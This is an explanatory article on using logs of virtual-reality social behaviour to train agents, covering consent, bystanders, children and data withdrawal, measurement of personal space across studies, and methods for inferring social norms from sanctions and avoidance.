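Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act is narrower and has sharper penalties. It covers retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. A private company must first explain in writing what it collects, why and for how long, and get a written release. People can sue for $1,000 over a negligent violation and $5,000 over a reckless or intentional one. The positions of a headset and two controllers aren't on the list, but camera-based hand tracking comes closer to a scan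 of hand geometry. Meta doesn't store pose data from users in Illinois and Texas. It doesn't say why, but both states have biometric laws. Software that identifies who is speaking by voice may create a voiceprint, which a developer can avoid by storing each headset's microphone audio separately.

### Bystanders

A log of social behaviour always involves more than one person, and they may not all have agreed to be recorded. Bystanders are recorded because they were near someone who had agreed. Medal's setting applies to an account, so a player who has switched it off, or has never heard of Medal, can still appear in a clip that a teammate uploads. In virtual reality, other users can also collect the motion data that the server sends to their devices, and Nair and colleagues point out that this kind of collection is among the hardest to detect.

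Deleting the bystanders afterwards damages the record. A discussion group of six people has 15 distances between pairs, and deleting one person who refuses consent removes five of them, a third of the total. The remaining data can also mislead an agent. If the deleted person spoke for 20 seconds, the log now shows five people facing an empty spot in silence, and an agent trained on it might learn that long silences are normal. If someone moved aside to let that person through, the log shows a step with no apparent reason. A developer should at least mark these stretches and keep them out of training.

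The strictest rule is to use a session only if everyone in it agreed. If each person has a 92% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, all six members of a group will agree about 61% of the time, and all 20 people in a busy public room about 19% of the time. The remaining sessions will therefore over-represent smaller gatherings and people who don't mind being watched. We don't know whether those people also stand closer together than others do, but a difference like that would affect the norms an agent learns.

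A private room with a clear notice at the door avoids much of this. People can read the notice before anything records them and go elsewhere if they object, a choice the Stanford students didn't have.

### Children

A log of almost any popular Roblox game will include data from children, because just under 40% of the platform's users are 13 or younger. Roblox reports 144 million daily users, so at that share more than 50 million of them would be in this age group.

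In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) generally requires a company to get a parent's verifiable consent before it collects personal information from a child under 13. An amended rule, with a compliance deadline of 22 April 2026, expands the definition of personal information to include biometric identifiers that can be used to recognise a person automatically, such as gait patterns. It doesn't list head and hand motion, but the *Beat Saber* result is good evidence that such motion can also be used this way. The rule also requires separate parental consent before a company discloses a child's information to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The Federal Trade Commission, which wrote the rule, has said that disclosure for training AI is not integral. A platform that uses the information to train its own characters isn't disclosing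 it to a third party, so it wouldn't need this separate consent.

Roblox asks children under 13 to get a parent's permission, but it doesn't require a parent's email address to open an account, so it may have no way to contact a parent for many of these children. Its policy limits the use of their device identifiers to a list of internal operations, such as keeping the service running and secure, and the list doesn't include training characters. In Europe, the GDPR sets the age at which children can consent to an online service at 16 but lets countries lower it to 13, so some 14-year-olds on a server might be able to consent for themselves while others can't.

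The cautious course is to leave children out of the data, but a developer first has to identify them. Users can easily invent a date of birth, and motion is a poor guide too. Nair and colleagues cite a small study of eight people in which motion data distinguished children from adults with 66% accuracy, when guessing would be right about half the time. Removing children also leaves the same gaps as removing any other bystander, so an adult who crouches to talk to a child will appear to be crouching in front of nobody.

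### Withdrawing after the agent has learned

A person can easily withdraw consent before training starts, because the developer only has to delete a file. Withdrawing is harder afterwards, because training spreads the file's influence across millions of the agent's numerical settings, and none of them corresponds to a single person.

Medal tells its users that opting out "will remove all of your past data", but the promise doesn't mention agents that General Intuition has already trained. Under Medal's *Privacy Requests (DSAR)*, deleting personal data may require deleting the account, and Medal may keep some data for legal, security or fraud-prevention reasons. The GDPR doesn't settle what happens to trained agents either. It lets people withdraw consent at any time and in many cases demand erasure, but withdrawal doesn't make earlier use unlawful, and the law's text never mentions trained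 models.

The sure way to remove someone's influence is to train the agent again without their data. A developer can reduce the retraining needed by dividing the data before training. Suppose 1,000 people have agreed to take part. The developer divides them into 20 groups of 50, trains a separate model on each group, and has the agent act on the models' combined prediction. If one person withdraws, the developer retrains only the model for that person's group, which is a twentieth of the work. If 20 people withdraw at once, the developer will on average have to retrain about 13 models, which removes most of the saving. Each model is also trained on less behaviour, which makes it worse at learning rare customs such as apologising after a collision.

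A withdrawal changes the agent more when the person leaving supplied more of the recorded hours. In the earlier example of 90 visitors and 10 regulars, each regular supplied about 9% of the hours, while a visitor who stayed for four hours supplied less than 0.1%. Losing one regular could noticeably shift the agent's manners.

Withdrawal also conflicts with anonymity. To delete someone's recording, a developer must know which one it is, so somebody has to keep a key that links people to files. Meta unlinks stored poses from accounts after 45 days, and presumably can't pick out one user's data on request after that. A project could have an outside party keep the key, just as Stanford had an outside party oversee its data collection. It could also tell people at the start when training will begin and what they can still withdraw afterwards.

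### Using research recordings for a commercial agent

BeatLeader players deliberately installed the add-on to compete for a place on a leaderboard. They knew that it shared their replays, and its privacy policy allowed data analysis. Nair and colleagues therefore had good grounds for using the recordings, and their study was exempt from full ethics review because the data already existed and was public. But few of the players can have expected their replays to help show that strangers could identify them. Consent to "analysis" in general also covers uses that nobody has thought of yet.

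The gap would be wider if a company used the Stanford recordings to train a shop assistant's avatar or a hospital robot. The students agreed to take part in a university study after discussing that study for an hour. Making money from their mannerisms is a different purpose, and the safeguards they heard about, such as the arbiter and the two committees, wouldn't apply at a company. The GDPR allows some reuse of personal data for scientific research, including privately funded research, but selling the resulting agent is much harder to describe as research.

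The clean solution is to ask for consent to each use separately, with one box on the form for the study, another for sharing with other researchers and a third for commercial training. This will reduce the amount of usable data. If only half of the participants tick the last box, and a company uses only sessions in which everyone did, fewer than 2% of six-person groups will qualify.

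## Measuring personal space and comparing it with physical life

Personal space is easy to measure from a log but harder to interpret. A short program can calculate the distance between any two people at any moment, and half an hour of conversation yields tens of thousands of distances for each pair. But some of those distances reflect the software more than people's manners, and people in headsets may not stand where they would in a physical room.

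### Hall's zones and equilibrium theory

The anthropologist Edward Hall coined the word "proxemics" for the study of how people use the space between them. Studying middle-class American adults, he divided the space around a person into four zones. The intimate zone extends to 0.45 metres, the personal zone to 1.2 metres and the social zone to 3.6 metres, with the public zone beyond that. The boundaries differ between cultures.

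Hall's zones depend partly on the senses. Williamson, Rossi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Social Density and its Impact on Behaviour in Virtual Environments* that people in each other's intimate zone may notice breath and body heat, while people in the social zone can see each other's whole bodies. A headset transmits no breath or heat, and the platform's sound settings determine how far a voice carries, so people in virtual worlds could plausibly ignore the zones.

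The psychologists Michael Argyle and Janet Dean proposed equilibrium theory, which connects distance with gaze. Standing close and making eye contact both signal intimacy, so the theory predicts that when one increases, people reduce the other to keep the overall level of intimacy comfortable. For example, strangers in a crowded lift can't step back, so they look at the door instead of at each other.

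Experiments with a single virtual character support this. *Proxemics and Social Interactions in an Instrumented Virtual Reality Workshop* (2021) describes one by Bailenson and colleagues, in which people in headsets kept farther from a virtual man who met their gaze, and moved out of his way when he approached. An agent therefore has to learn distance and gaze together. If it learned them separately, it might stare at someone from a distance that is acceptable only when it is looking elsewhere.

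### Snapshots from Second Life

Researchers logged avatars' positions long before headsets became common. *The Social Life of Small Graphical Chat Spaces* (1999) used 119 days of logs from three rooms of V-Chat, an early graphical chat program, and found that avatars clustered much as people do face to face. *The Unbearable Likeness of Being Digital* (Yee, Bailenson and colleagues, 2007) later tested whether some findings about distance and gaze in physical life also held in Second Life.

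Six research assistants explored the world's 688 zones over seven weeks. When they found at least two people interacting, they pressed a key to run a script that recorded the positions of the 16 nearest avatars within 200 metres, the direction each one faced, and whether its user was typing, which counted as talking. The assistants noted each avatar's apparent gender themselves. They skipped dance clubs, sex clubs, classrooms, casinos and cinemas, where the activity or furniture determines people's positions.

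The 417 snapshots contained 8,418 pairs of avatars, most of them too far apart to be in conversation. Yee and colleagues kept the 835 pairs within 3.66 metres (12 feet), the outer edge of Hall's social zone. On average, male pairs stood 2.36 metres apart, female pairs 2.34 metres and mixed pairs 2.09 metres.

According to the paper's abstract, male pairs kept larger distances than female pairs, as in physical life. These averages differ by only two centimetres, which is too little to support that claim. The statistically significant result was that mixed pairs stood closer than either kind of same-gender pair. The pattern in physical life was also doubtful. Yee and colleagues cite a review in which only 27 of 110 studies found the largest distances between men and the smallest between women.

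There is a further problem, which a calculation that isn't in the paper brings out. Suppose avatars have no preferred distance at all, and the second member of each pair is equally likely to be anywhere inside a circle of radius R = 3.66 metres around the first. Most of a circle's area lies towards its edge, so most of the distances are long:

average distance = 2R/3 = 2.44 metres

standard deviation = R/√18 = 0.86 metres

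The reported standard deviations are 0.82 metres for male pairs, 0.87 for female pairs and 0.91 for mixed pairs. The same-gender averages are within about 10 centimetres of what random placement would give, so they may reflect the 3.66-metre cut-off more than social norms. Mixed pairs stood 35 centimetres closer than they would under random placement, which is better evidence of a preference, but some of them may have been couples. Yee and colleagues acknowledge that their method couldn't distinguish people meeting for the first time from people who met every week.

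Avatars in Second Life clearly gather. If they had been scattered evenly over a circle with a 200-metre radius, only about three of the 8,418 pairs would have been within 3.66 metres of each other. The assistants found 835, though they had been looking for groups. But the averages alone don't show that people prefer a particular distance within a group. A chart of all 835 distances would be more informative. If avatars were placed at random, about 11% of these pairs would stand within 1.2 metres, and the number of pairs would rise steadily with distance up to the 3.66-metre cut-off. A preferred distance would instead produce a peak before the cut-off.

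Yee and colleagues measured gaze by adding together the angles by which each avatar in a pair faced away from the other. This "gaze sum" is 0 degrees when the avatars face each other and 360 when they stand back to back. Avatars facing in random directions would average 180 degrees. The observed averages were between 128 and 140 for the three kinds of pair, so avatars tended to face each other. Pairs who stood closer together faced each other less directly, as equilibrium theory predicts, but the correlation was only 0.10, so distance accounts for about 1% of the variation in gaze.

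Male pairs indoors faced each other least, with an average gaze sum of 158 degrees. Yee and colleagues suggest that small rooms prevented these pairs from keeping their distance, so they looked away instead. But they found no significant difference between indoor and outdoor distances, which counts against this explanation.

### Eight weeks of class discussions

Miller and colleagues had much longer recordings, from 232 consenting students who met in headsets once a week for eight weeks. A session of average length gives about 56,000 distances for each pair, and the researchers needed one number to summarise them.

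Some earlier experiments had used the smallest distance between two people. That works badly on ENGAGE, because one careless teleport can bring the minimum close to zero, and longer sessions leave more time for such accidents. Miller and colleagues instead sorted each pair's distances and took the 150th smallest. This ignores the closest five seconds, which they judged long enough for someone who had teleported onto a classmate to notice and move. A somewhat different cut-off didn't change their results.

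The 150th smallest distance is still close to the minimum, and each pair spent more than 99% of the session farther apart. An agent that used it as its usual distance would spend the whole discussion about as close as the students came for a few seconds. For the same reason, these figures are not directly comparable with the Second Life averages, which come from single moments.

By this measure, a typical pair stood 1.44 metres apart in the first week and 2.31 metres apart in the eighth, an increase of about 7% a week. Miller and colleagues think the distance grew because the students were adapting to the medium, though people might be expected to stand closer as they get to know each other. Most of the time, the platform played every voice at the same volume at any distance, so nobody had to stand close to hear, and some activities involved large 3D models that people needed to step back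 from. A robot that copied the students' behaviour in week eight would stand 60% farther away than one that copied week one, for reasons that mostly wouldn't apply in a physical seminar room.

The virtual room also affected the distance between students. In the second of the two terms, when students met in 192 different environments, a typical pair stayed 1.53 metres apart in open spaces and 1.24 metres apart in confined ones. Being indoors or outdoors made no significant difference. Distances varied more between sessions than between pairs of students. One standard deviation either side of the average ran from 1.02 to 2.04 metres for sessions and from 1.15 to 1.80 metres for pairs. This is a good reason to give an agent information about the activity and the room.

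Male pairs stood closest together, at 1.33 metres, followed by female pairs at 1.42 metres and all other pairs at 1.53 metres. In Second Life, mixed pairs had stood closest. The two field studies disagree too much to justify programming an agent to keep different distances from men and women.

Williamson and colleagues tested a more extreme difference in room size, putting 48 people, in groups of six plus a facilitator, into circular virtual rooms with a radius of either 2.5 or 26.5 metres. Everyone sat on a physical chair and moved with the controllers. In the small room, people formed a ring against the wall, found it "claustrophobic" and kept wanting to step back. In the large room, they spread out across Hall's social and public zones.

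The large room gives better evidence of what people prefer. Two people placed at random in the small room would stand about 2.3 metres apart on average, which is already in Hall's social zone, so the distances measured there may mostly result from the room's size. In the large room they would stand about 24 metres apart, so people who talk from a few metres away have chosen to come together. Some participants also used distance expressively. In a game about spotting lies, one moved closer when accusing someone, "just to see how they react".

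The measured distance also depends on when researchers record it. In *Investigating proxemics behaviors towards individuals, pairs, and groups in virtual reality*, participants walked freely around a virtual city wearing an eye-tracking headset, and the researchers recorded the distance to a simulated pedestrian whenever a participant looked at the pedestrian's head. The median distance to lone pedestrians was 3.18 Unity units (a unit normally represents a metre), and the distances to pairs and groups were not significantly different. The study measured how far away participants were when they looked at a pedestrian, and they may have been comfortable much closer.

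### Why a ring of people can imitate equilibrium theory

Miller and colleagues also tested equilibrium theory. For each pair, they picked a random moment when the two were within 3.66 metres of each other and compared the distance between them with their gaze sum. As the theory predicts, pairs with a gaze sum of 180 degrees, such as two people facing the same way, stood closer together than pairs looking straight at each other, by 20 centimetres.

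The shape of a group could produce the same result, though. If six people stand evenly spaced in a ring with a radius of 1.5 metres, all facing the middle, neighbours are 1.5 metres apart and each faces 60 degrees away from the other, giving a gaze sum of 120 degrees. People on opposite sides are 3 metres apart and look straight at each other, giving a gaze sum of 0. Closer pairs look at each other less, even though nobody is avoiding eye contact.

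Both field studies included pairs from larger groups, so some or all of the effect they found may come from this geometry. The experiments with a single virtual character don't have this problem, so they are better evidence for the theory. This matters to developers because an agent that learned from rings of people to look away from whoever is nearest might do the same with the only person in the room. A developer could avoid this by also training the agent on two-person conversations and giving it the positions of everyone else in the group.

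### What distorts the distances

People stand closer to virtual characters after teleporting to them than after walking. In *The Impact of Navigation on Proxemics in an Immersive Virtual Environment*, Connolly, Buck and colleagues (2025) asked 70 students to approach AI characters in a virtual gallery, both by walking and by teleporting, and find out a fact about a painting. The average distance between heads during the conversation was 152 centimetres after walking and 131 after teleporting.

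The students probably didn't prefer to stand closer when they teleported. They said it was harder to get into position, and they worried more about colliding with the character. Someone who lands slightly too close may also decide that another small teleport isn't worth the trouble. A robot trained on the teleporters' distances would stand about 20 centimetres closer than people choose to when they can walk.

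The Stanford recordings show a similar difference. When Miller and colleagues asked groups to keep teleporting and joystick movement to a minimum, the typical pair's distance was 1.57 metres, compared with 1.21 metres for groups without that instruction. Many students kept using the controls despite the instruction. Groups that teleport more will also land close to others by accident more often, which could lower a near-minimum distance even if nobody's preferred distance changed.

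A smaller and newer study, *Close Enough* (Connolly and McDonnell, 2026), found no such effect. Ten people placed a virtual woman at a comfortable talking distance, which averaged 1.31 metres. When they teleported to AI characters, they talked from 1.62 metres on average, a difference that could be chance in a group of ten. The large open setting may have encouraged them to stand farther away, or people may be poor judges of their own preferences. A study of ten people can't overturn a result from 70, but it gives developers reason to be wary of adding 21 centimetres to every distance that follows a teleport.

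Connolly and McDonnell also tested software that secretly moved people's landing spots to match the distance they had said they preferred. Only one of the ten participants suspected anything, and participants reported less anxiety about personal space. If a platform adopted this technique, its log would record distances that the software chose but users believed were their own. A developer could still recover the users' choices if the log stored both where each person chose to land and where they actually landed.

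Avatar size causes a different error, because the distance between two heads does not reflect the width of the bodies. If two avatars are each half a metre wide and their heads are 1.2 metres apart, the gap between their bodies is 70 centimetres. If one of them is instead a bear 1.5 metres wide, the gap is only 20 centimetres. Without the avatars' dimensions in the log, the two cases would appear equally polite.

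People in headsets also misjudge distance. In *Revisiting Distance Perception with Scaled Embodied Cues in Social Virtual Reality*, Choudhary, Gottsacker and colleagues showed 38 people an avatar standing 3, 5 or 7 metres away. With full-body avatars, people's spoken estimates were 30% too short on average. When they closed their eyes, stepped sideways and pointed to where the avatar had been, the error was 5.5%. When the avatar was only a floating head, people overestimated the distance, by 5% when speaking and 23% when pointing. In the spoken estimates, people judged bigger floating heads to be closer and smaller ones farther away, but resizing the head on a full-body avatar had no significant effect.

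So a log may record the exact distance between two avatars while the people controlling them act on a different impression of it. This would be hard to correct for, because Choudhary and colleagues tested distances longer than those in most conversations, and Connolly and colleagues report that studies of shorter distances disagree about whether people overestimate or underestimate them. The error may also vary from person to person. PsyPost's *Misjudging personal space drives the need for distance in socially anxious people* describes a study of 106 adults in a virtual café, led by Stefania Bucur at Radboud University. The study linked socially anxious people's larger distances to misjudging how close others were.

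Personal-space bubbles keep close approaches out of the record. Meta added one called Personal Boundary to Horizon Worlds in 2022. It kept avatars roughly 1.2 metres (four feet) apart by default, and Meta later let users adjust it. Hall's personal zone also ends at 1.2 metres, so a researcher using logs from people with the original setting could wrongly conclude that nobody ever lets a friend into that zone.

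Suppose five pairs want to stand 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6 metres apart, an average of 1.2 metres. If a boundary keeps them at least 1.2 metres apart, the logged distances are 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6, which average 1.32 metres. The logged average is too high, and the log doesn't show that two of the pairs wanted to be closer. A developer who knows about the boundary can treat every logged distance of 1.2 metres as "1.2 or less", and one who doesn't could suspect a boundary from a spike at exactly that value in a chart of the distances.

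Other protections affect movement logs in different ways. Connolly and McDonnell report that Rec Room limited where people could land by stopping them from teleporting too close to others. On some other platforms, an avatar that enters someone's personal space becomes invisible, so a log can contain overlaps that users didn't see, as it can when someone blocks another user on VRChat. These features are often off by default, so two people in the same room may have different limits.

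### The same people in person and in a headset

The most direct way to compare virtual and physical distances is to measure the same people in both settings. *Personal space increases during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Holt, Zapetis and colleagues, 2022) reports this comparison for 19 adults in Boston. *Psychological and physiological evidence for an initial ‘Rough Sketch’ calculation* (Tootell, Zapetis and colleagues, 2021) reports further results from what appears to be the same group.

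Each participant faced a stranger from the laboratory's staff, who started 3 metres away and walked slowly forward. Participants said "okay" when the stranger reached the distance they would normally keep from someone they had just met. In other trials, the participant approached the stranger. Everyone also did both versions in a headset, with avatars instead of people.

| Average distance chosen | In person | In a headset |
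|---|---|---|
| The other person approaches | 83 cm | 92 cm |
| The participant approaches | 67 cm | 74 cm |

The participants kept about 10% more distance in the headset than in person. This difference was small compared with the variation among individuals, which had a standard deviation of about 25 centimetres. Someone who wanted more room in person usually wanted more room in the headset too. Tootell and colleagues found correlations between the two settings of 0.73 when the other person approached and 0.70 when the participant did, so the distance in one setting accounts for about half of the variation in the other.

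The researchers also measured discomfort by placing people and avatars at between a quarter and four times each participant's preferred distance. Participants rated how uncomfortable they felt, and electrodes on the hand measured skin conductance, which rises as people sweat. Both measures rose steeply when the person or avatar came well inside the preferred distance. Skin conductance did not differ significantly between people and avatars, although the two were easy to tell apart. According to *Differential Physiological Responses to Proxemic and Facial Threats in Virtual Avatar Interactions* (2025), earlier research also found that the response grows with the number of avatars.

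This is good evidence that people bring their own sense of personal space into virtual reality. It doesn't show that distances in a virtual group discussion match those in a physical one, because the participants met one stranger at a time, had to keep eye contact, didn't have a conversation, and couldn't teleport to the other person.

In the in-person trials, staff measured between the tips of the two people's shoes, while Miller and colleagues measured between heads. If a shoe's tip is about 15 centimetres in front of the head, 83 centimetres between shoes corresponds to about 113 centimetres between heads. A developer who treated the shoe distance as a head distance would teach the agent to stand about 30 centimetres too close.

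The 10% gap between preferred distances in virtual and physical space can also change. Twelve of the participants returned in the second half of 2020, during the pandemic. When the other person approached, their preferred distance had grown to 125 centimetres both in person, a 58% increase, and in the headset, a 34% increase. The gap had closed in about ten months. The participants kept more distance even from avatars, although avatars can't infect anyone.

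Events outside the virtual world may therefore affect the distances recorded in a log. The Stanford students met in the summer and autumn of 2021, during the pandemic. If the pandemic affected them as it had affected the Boston participants, they stood farther apart than they would have in 2019, and an agent that learned from them would stand too far away from people who have since gone back to their old habits.

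## Deciding which regularities are norms

Suppose a log shows that audience members in a virtual lecture hall never go on stage during a talk. They may think it would be rude, which would make staying off a norm. But the software may stop avatars at the edge of the stage, or people may stay on the floor because they can't see the slides from anywhere else. They may also stay where they arrived out of habit, and nobody would mind if they moved.

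A developer can check some of these explanations. Walking a test avatar towards the stage will show whether the software blocks it. If people also keep off the stage during talks without slides, wanting to see the slides can't be the whole reason. Telling a norm from a habit is harder and usually depends on how people react when someone breaks the pattern.

### The evidence in a log

Sanctions are the most direct evidence of a norm, and a platform can record the ones applied by pressing a button. On the social VR platform AltspaceVR, moderators could mute people, remove them from an event or block them from an area, according to The Wire's *what being a metaverse bouncer taught me*. Other sanctions can be missed if the log contains only movements. Legally Sociable's *Forming social norms in the metaverse* quotes a moderator who messaged an attendee to step back from a speaker. In a movement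 log, the attendee would seem to have stepped back unprompted, out of courtesy.

Repairs and apologies by the person who broke a rule can also be evidence of a norm. If someone teleports onto another person, moves off and says sorry, the apology suggests that they believe a rule applies, even if the other person never reacts. Moving off without a word is weaker evidence, because they might just want to clear their view. A developer could test for this by comparing how quickly people move off another person with how quickly they move off a piece of furniture.

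The absence of an act is evidence of a norm only if people had a reason to do it. Suppose the shortest way to a whiteboard runs between two people who are talking. If 40 people need the whiteboard and all of them walk around the pair, each detour is evidence of a norm against walking between people in conversation.

Newcomers can reveal a norm by changing their behaviour to match everyone else's. The moderator reports that new users often pat strangers on the head, which the event organisers discourage. If a newcomer pats people on the first visit and has stopped by the fifth, they may have learned a norm, or the novelty may have worn off. Following the same person into another community would help distinguish the two. If they start patting people again there, lost novelty doesn't explain why they stopped. The Stanford students' growing distances are poor evidence of newcomers adopting a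 norm, because nearly everyone was new at once and had no established group to match.

### Tracing a sanction back to its cause

*Norm Identification in Multi-agent Societies* (Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues, 2010) presents a method for an agent that can recognise a sanction, such as yelling, but doesn't know what provoked it. The input is an ordered list of who did what, with the sanctions marked. The researchers assume the agent can already recognise sanctions, which is itself difficult.

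When one agent sanctions another, the observer looks at the offender's last few acts, for example the last three. It discards very common acts, such as walking, on the assumption that they are unlikely to be the cause of the sanction. It then counts how often each remaining act, or sequence of acts, came before a sanction. Acts or sequences that pass a chosen threshold become candidate norms, and the observer asks a nearby agent whether each candidate is a norm.

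The researchers tested this in a simulated park with 100 agents, four of which punished littering. With a threshold of 50%, one observer suspected eating, littering, and eating followed by littering. With a threshold of 100%, it missed littering and suspected only eating, presumably because agents tended to eat before they littered. Discarding common acts would also be risky in a virtual world, where crowding might be both common and resented.

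*Social norm recommendation for virtual agent societies* proposes advising people in virtual worlds about local norms and identifies another weakness in the earlier method, which ignores the times when an act goes unpunished. For example, an act that comes before five out of ten sanctions looks like a plausible cause. But if it also occurred 15 times without a sanction, only five of its 20 occurrences led to punishment. The newer method ranks acts by this second proportion and looks for a small set of acts that could account for every sanction.

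In simulations with one norm and some acts much more common than others, the change cut the average number of false norms per run from 5.6 to 0.13 but raised the average number of missed norms from 0.06 to 0.12. The system also recommends ignoring some norms when punishment for breaking them has become rare. That would be bad advice wherever people care about a rule but seldom enforce it.

### Ten pats on the head

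In *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (2016), Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues replaced the threshold with odds. For each possible norm, they calculated how much more likely the observations would be if that norm existed than if there were no norms.

An invented example shows how this works for sanctions. In a log, people pat strangers' avatars on the head ten times. Three recipients step back or block the person, and seven do nothing visible. Suppose recipients react in one of these ways 30% of the time where a norm forbids patting. Where no norm forbids it, they do so 5% of the time, because people also step back for other reasons. The probability of this particular record is:

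with the norm: 0.3³ × 0.7⁷ = 0.00222

without the norm: 0.05³ × 0.95⁷ = 0.0000873

The first number is about 25 times the second, so the evidence favours the norm by about 25 to 1. The developer multiplies this by the odds they gave the norm beforehand to get the odds that it exists. If they started at even odds, the norm's probability is now about 96%. If they started at 10 to 1 against, it is about 72%.

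The result depends heavily on the 5%. In a room where people often move about, the figure might be 15%, and the evidence would favour the norm by only 2 to 1. A developer can estimate this figure from the log by counting how often people step back when nobody has touched them. The 30% is harder to estimate because it requires recordings from places where the norm is already known to hold.

The calculation also treats the ten pats as separate pieces of evidence. If one person did all the patting, the recipients may have been reacting to that person and might not have minded a pat from anyone else.

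### When people don't react

Some people who hate being patted will freeze, leave the room or put up with it. Suppose two of the three people who reacted had frozen or left instead, and the log didn't count either response as a reaction. The log would then show one reaction in ten, and with the same 30% and 5%, the evidence would favour there being no norm by 2.6 to 1, even though the recipients' views on patting were the same.

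If the developer knows that two thirds of reactions go unseen, they can lower the expected rate of visible reactions from 30% to 10%. The evidence then favours the norm by only 1.2 to 1, which is almost no evidence. Counting every departure as a sanction wouldn't necessarily help, because people also leave for unrelated reasons. And if everyone who minds the patting tolerates it silently, the log looks the same as if nobody minded. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) lists detecting unenforced prohibitions among its research questions.

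Avoidance can help when people don't react. Cranefield and colleagues also use the routes people choose, assuming that the observer knows where each person is going and how they could get there. If two routes to the whiteboard are equally good and one runs between the two people talking, half the walkers should take that one when there is no norm. If a norm forbids it and people choose to comply 99% of the time, almost everyone will go round. Each person who goes round nearly doubles the odds of a norm, so ten in a row multiply them by almost 1,000. Each person who walks between the pair divides the odds by 100.

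This calculation rules out chance but not a shared preference. If everyone finds the other route more pleasant, the odds rise just as fast.

Cranefield and colleagues tested the full method on computer-generated journeys through a random network of 35 points, with seven norms in force. In the simulated society, others noticed 99% of violations and punished 99% of those, so one punished violation multiplied the odds by about 98. Few virtual worlds are likely to enforce norms so strictly.

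When violations were rare, an agent that had seen 20 journeys accepted about 96% of the routes that obeyed the norms, but only 65% of the routes it chose obeyed them. The method of Savarimuthu and colleagues accepted only 5% of the norm-obeying routes, because it inferred norms that ruled out nearly everything. The comparison may favour the newer method, since the test used norms of the form it was designed to find.

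### Learning from compliance alone

To identify norms, the learner in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (2024) looks for behaviour that goes against an agent's own interests, and does not rely on sanctions. In their simulated world, agents collect apples for points, and the apples grow back more slowly if nobody cleans the river.

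The learner observes all of the other agents' actions, is given their goals, and starts with a list of 68 possible norms. One forbids taking apples from someone else's territory, and another requires cleaners to clean the river when it is more than 30% dirty. At each step, the learner calculates how likely the other agents' actions would be under each norm and updates that norm's probability. If an agent passes up apples in a neighbour's territory, the rule against taking them becomes more probable. The learner assumes that all agents share the same norms, so it can pool evidence from all of them.

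A learning agent watched three experienced agents follow five norms for 300 steps, and accepted a norm when it was at least 95% confident in it. On average, it accepted 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real. That is roughly 13 accepted norms, nine of them false. After 75 steps, 47% of the accepted norms had been real, so further observation added false norms faster than real ones.

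Some of the false norms merely overlapped with real ones. In other cases, the learner mistook circumstances for rules. For instance, regular cleaning kept the river from getting more than 55% dirty, so the learner never saw anyone move when it was dirtier than that and concluded that nobody may. Similarly, if nobody ever plays music in a virtual room, an agent might conclude that dancing is forbidden there.

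The learner also did poorly on a duty that was hard to carry out. Farmers had to pay cleaners in apples, but they had to catch the cleaners first. After 300 steps the learner gave this norm an average probability of only 40%, probably because it treated failed attempts as evidence that no duty existed. Applying the method to a real social room would be harder, because the observer would have to know what people want. For example, someone who keeps away from a group may be polite or just shy.

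In another experiment, three learners started with no established norms and came to share some by watching one another. Many of these norms served no purpose. If several AI characters share a virtual world, its log may therefore contain norms that the characters created. A developer who wants an agent to learn from people should remove the characters' behaviour from the log, or at least label it.

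Large language models can propose norms without a fixed list, but they are not yet reliable at it. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put models into simulated cafés and shops with a hidden, arbitrary norm, such as which door to leave by or what shape a queue should take. Agents could always break the norm and still finish their tasks, so neither the software's limits nor a shared goal could explain why others obeyed. A red X marked anyone who broke the norm.

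After 200 steps of learning, the best model completed its task without a violation in 55.3% of new episodes. Models could sometimes learn from their own penalties but struggled to learn from other agents' behaviour and penalties, and further training helped little. This is a serious problem for learning from logs, because every sanction in a log was imposed on someone else.

### Whose sanctions count

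All these tests used simulated societies, where the researchers had written the norms and could check the answers. In a real community, people may disagree about what the norms are. In the simulated park, four punishers out of 100 agents were enough to establish a norm against littering, and other agents dropped a norm when they no longer saw anyone enforce it. A developer who copied this method would let a few opinionated users who often block people set the rules for a whole platform.

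Savarimuthu and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could punish others at random, but expect that asking other agents would expose such punishments. Cranefield and colleagues suggest giving less weight to anyone who often sanctions trustworthy agents. This would help against a troll, but if trust comes from popularity, the objections of an unpopular group would count for less. For acts done to someone's avatar, such as patting, it makes more sense to give the recipient's reaction the most weight.

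A harder problem arises when a majority penalises a minority for harmless conduct. Suppose people speak Portuguese ten times in a mostly English-speaking room, and someone mutes them three of those times. If the reaction rates are the same as in the patting example, the evidence for a norm against speaking Portuguese is again 25 to 1. The inference could be correct, since the regulars may expect one another to speak English and be ready to punish anyone who doesn't. An agent that adopted the norm might ignore Portuguese speakers or mute them itself. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) warns that norms that emerge among AI agents can lead to hidden hierarchies and discrimination, especially when those norms govern access to shared resources or opportunities.

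Developers therefore need to decide separately whether a norm exists and whether the agent should follow it. They can ask whom the act harms, whom the penalty harms, and whether the penalty falls mainly on one group. But a developer who rejects every rule that seems pointless will also reject customs that people value. The moderator quoted by Legally Sociable describes meditation events where people could be removed just for moving around too much. That would be absurd at a party, but people came to these events for quiet. An agent can usually follow such a rule without giving up much, but it should need a much stronger reason to penalise someone else for breaking one.

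### Asking people and reading the rules

Researchers can ask people directly what they silently tolerate, but the answers give an unclear picture of what is forbidden. Malle and colleagues showed 80 people pictures of places such as a library and a restaurant, and asked what one is supposed to do or not allowed to do there. Another 100 people then judged whether particular norms applied to a scene. More than 90% recognised the things one is supposed to do there, and about half also accepted requirements taken from other scenes. Prohibitions were less clear, as about 80% recognised those that belonged to the scene but about 70% also accepted those from other scenes.

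Few people could say in centimetres how close is too close, but researchers can get the distances from a log and ask the people in it whether they minded. If eight of ten people whose heads were patted say they disliked it, that is much better evidence of a norm against patting than a log showing that they took three steps back.

Written community rules help most with serious acts that are too rare to study in a log, and less with minor rudeness. The moderator places head-patting in a grey area, "rude but not totally offensive", and says that strictness varied with the event and the platform. The people who write the rules and the people who use the rooms may also want different things.

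Malle and colleagues recommend starting with norms gathered from people, training materials and manuals, and refining them through feedback. In a virtual world, a developer could start with the written rules and interviews, then search the log for sanctions and avoided acts that nobody had mentioned, and ask the community about each one. Even the nine false norms in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's simulation would do little damage here, because people could reject them before the agent acted on them.

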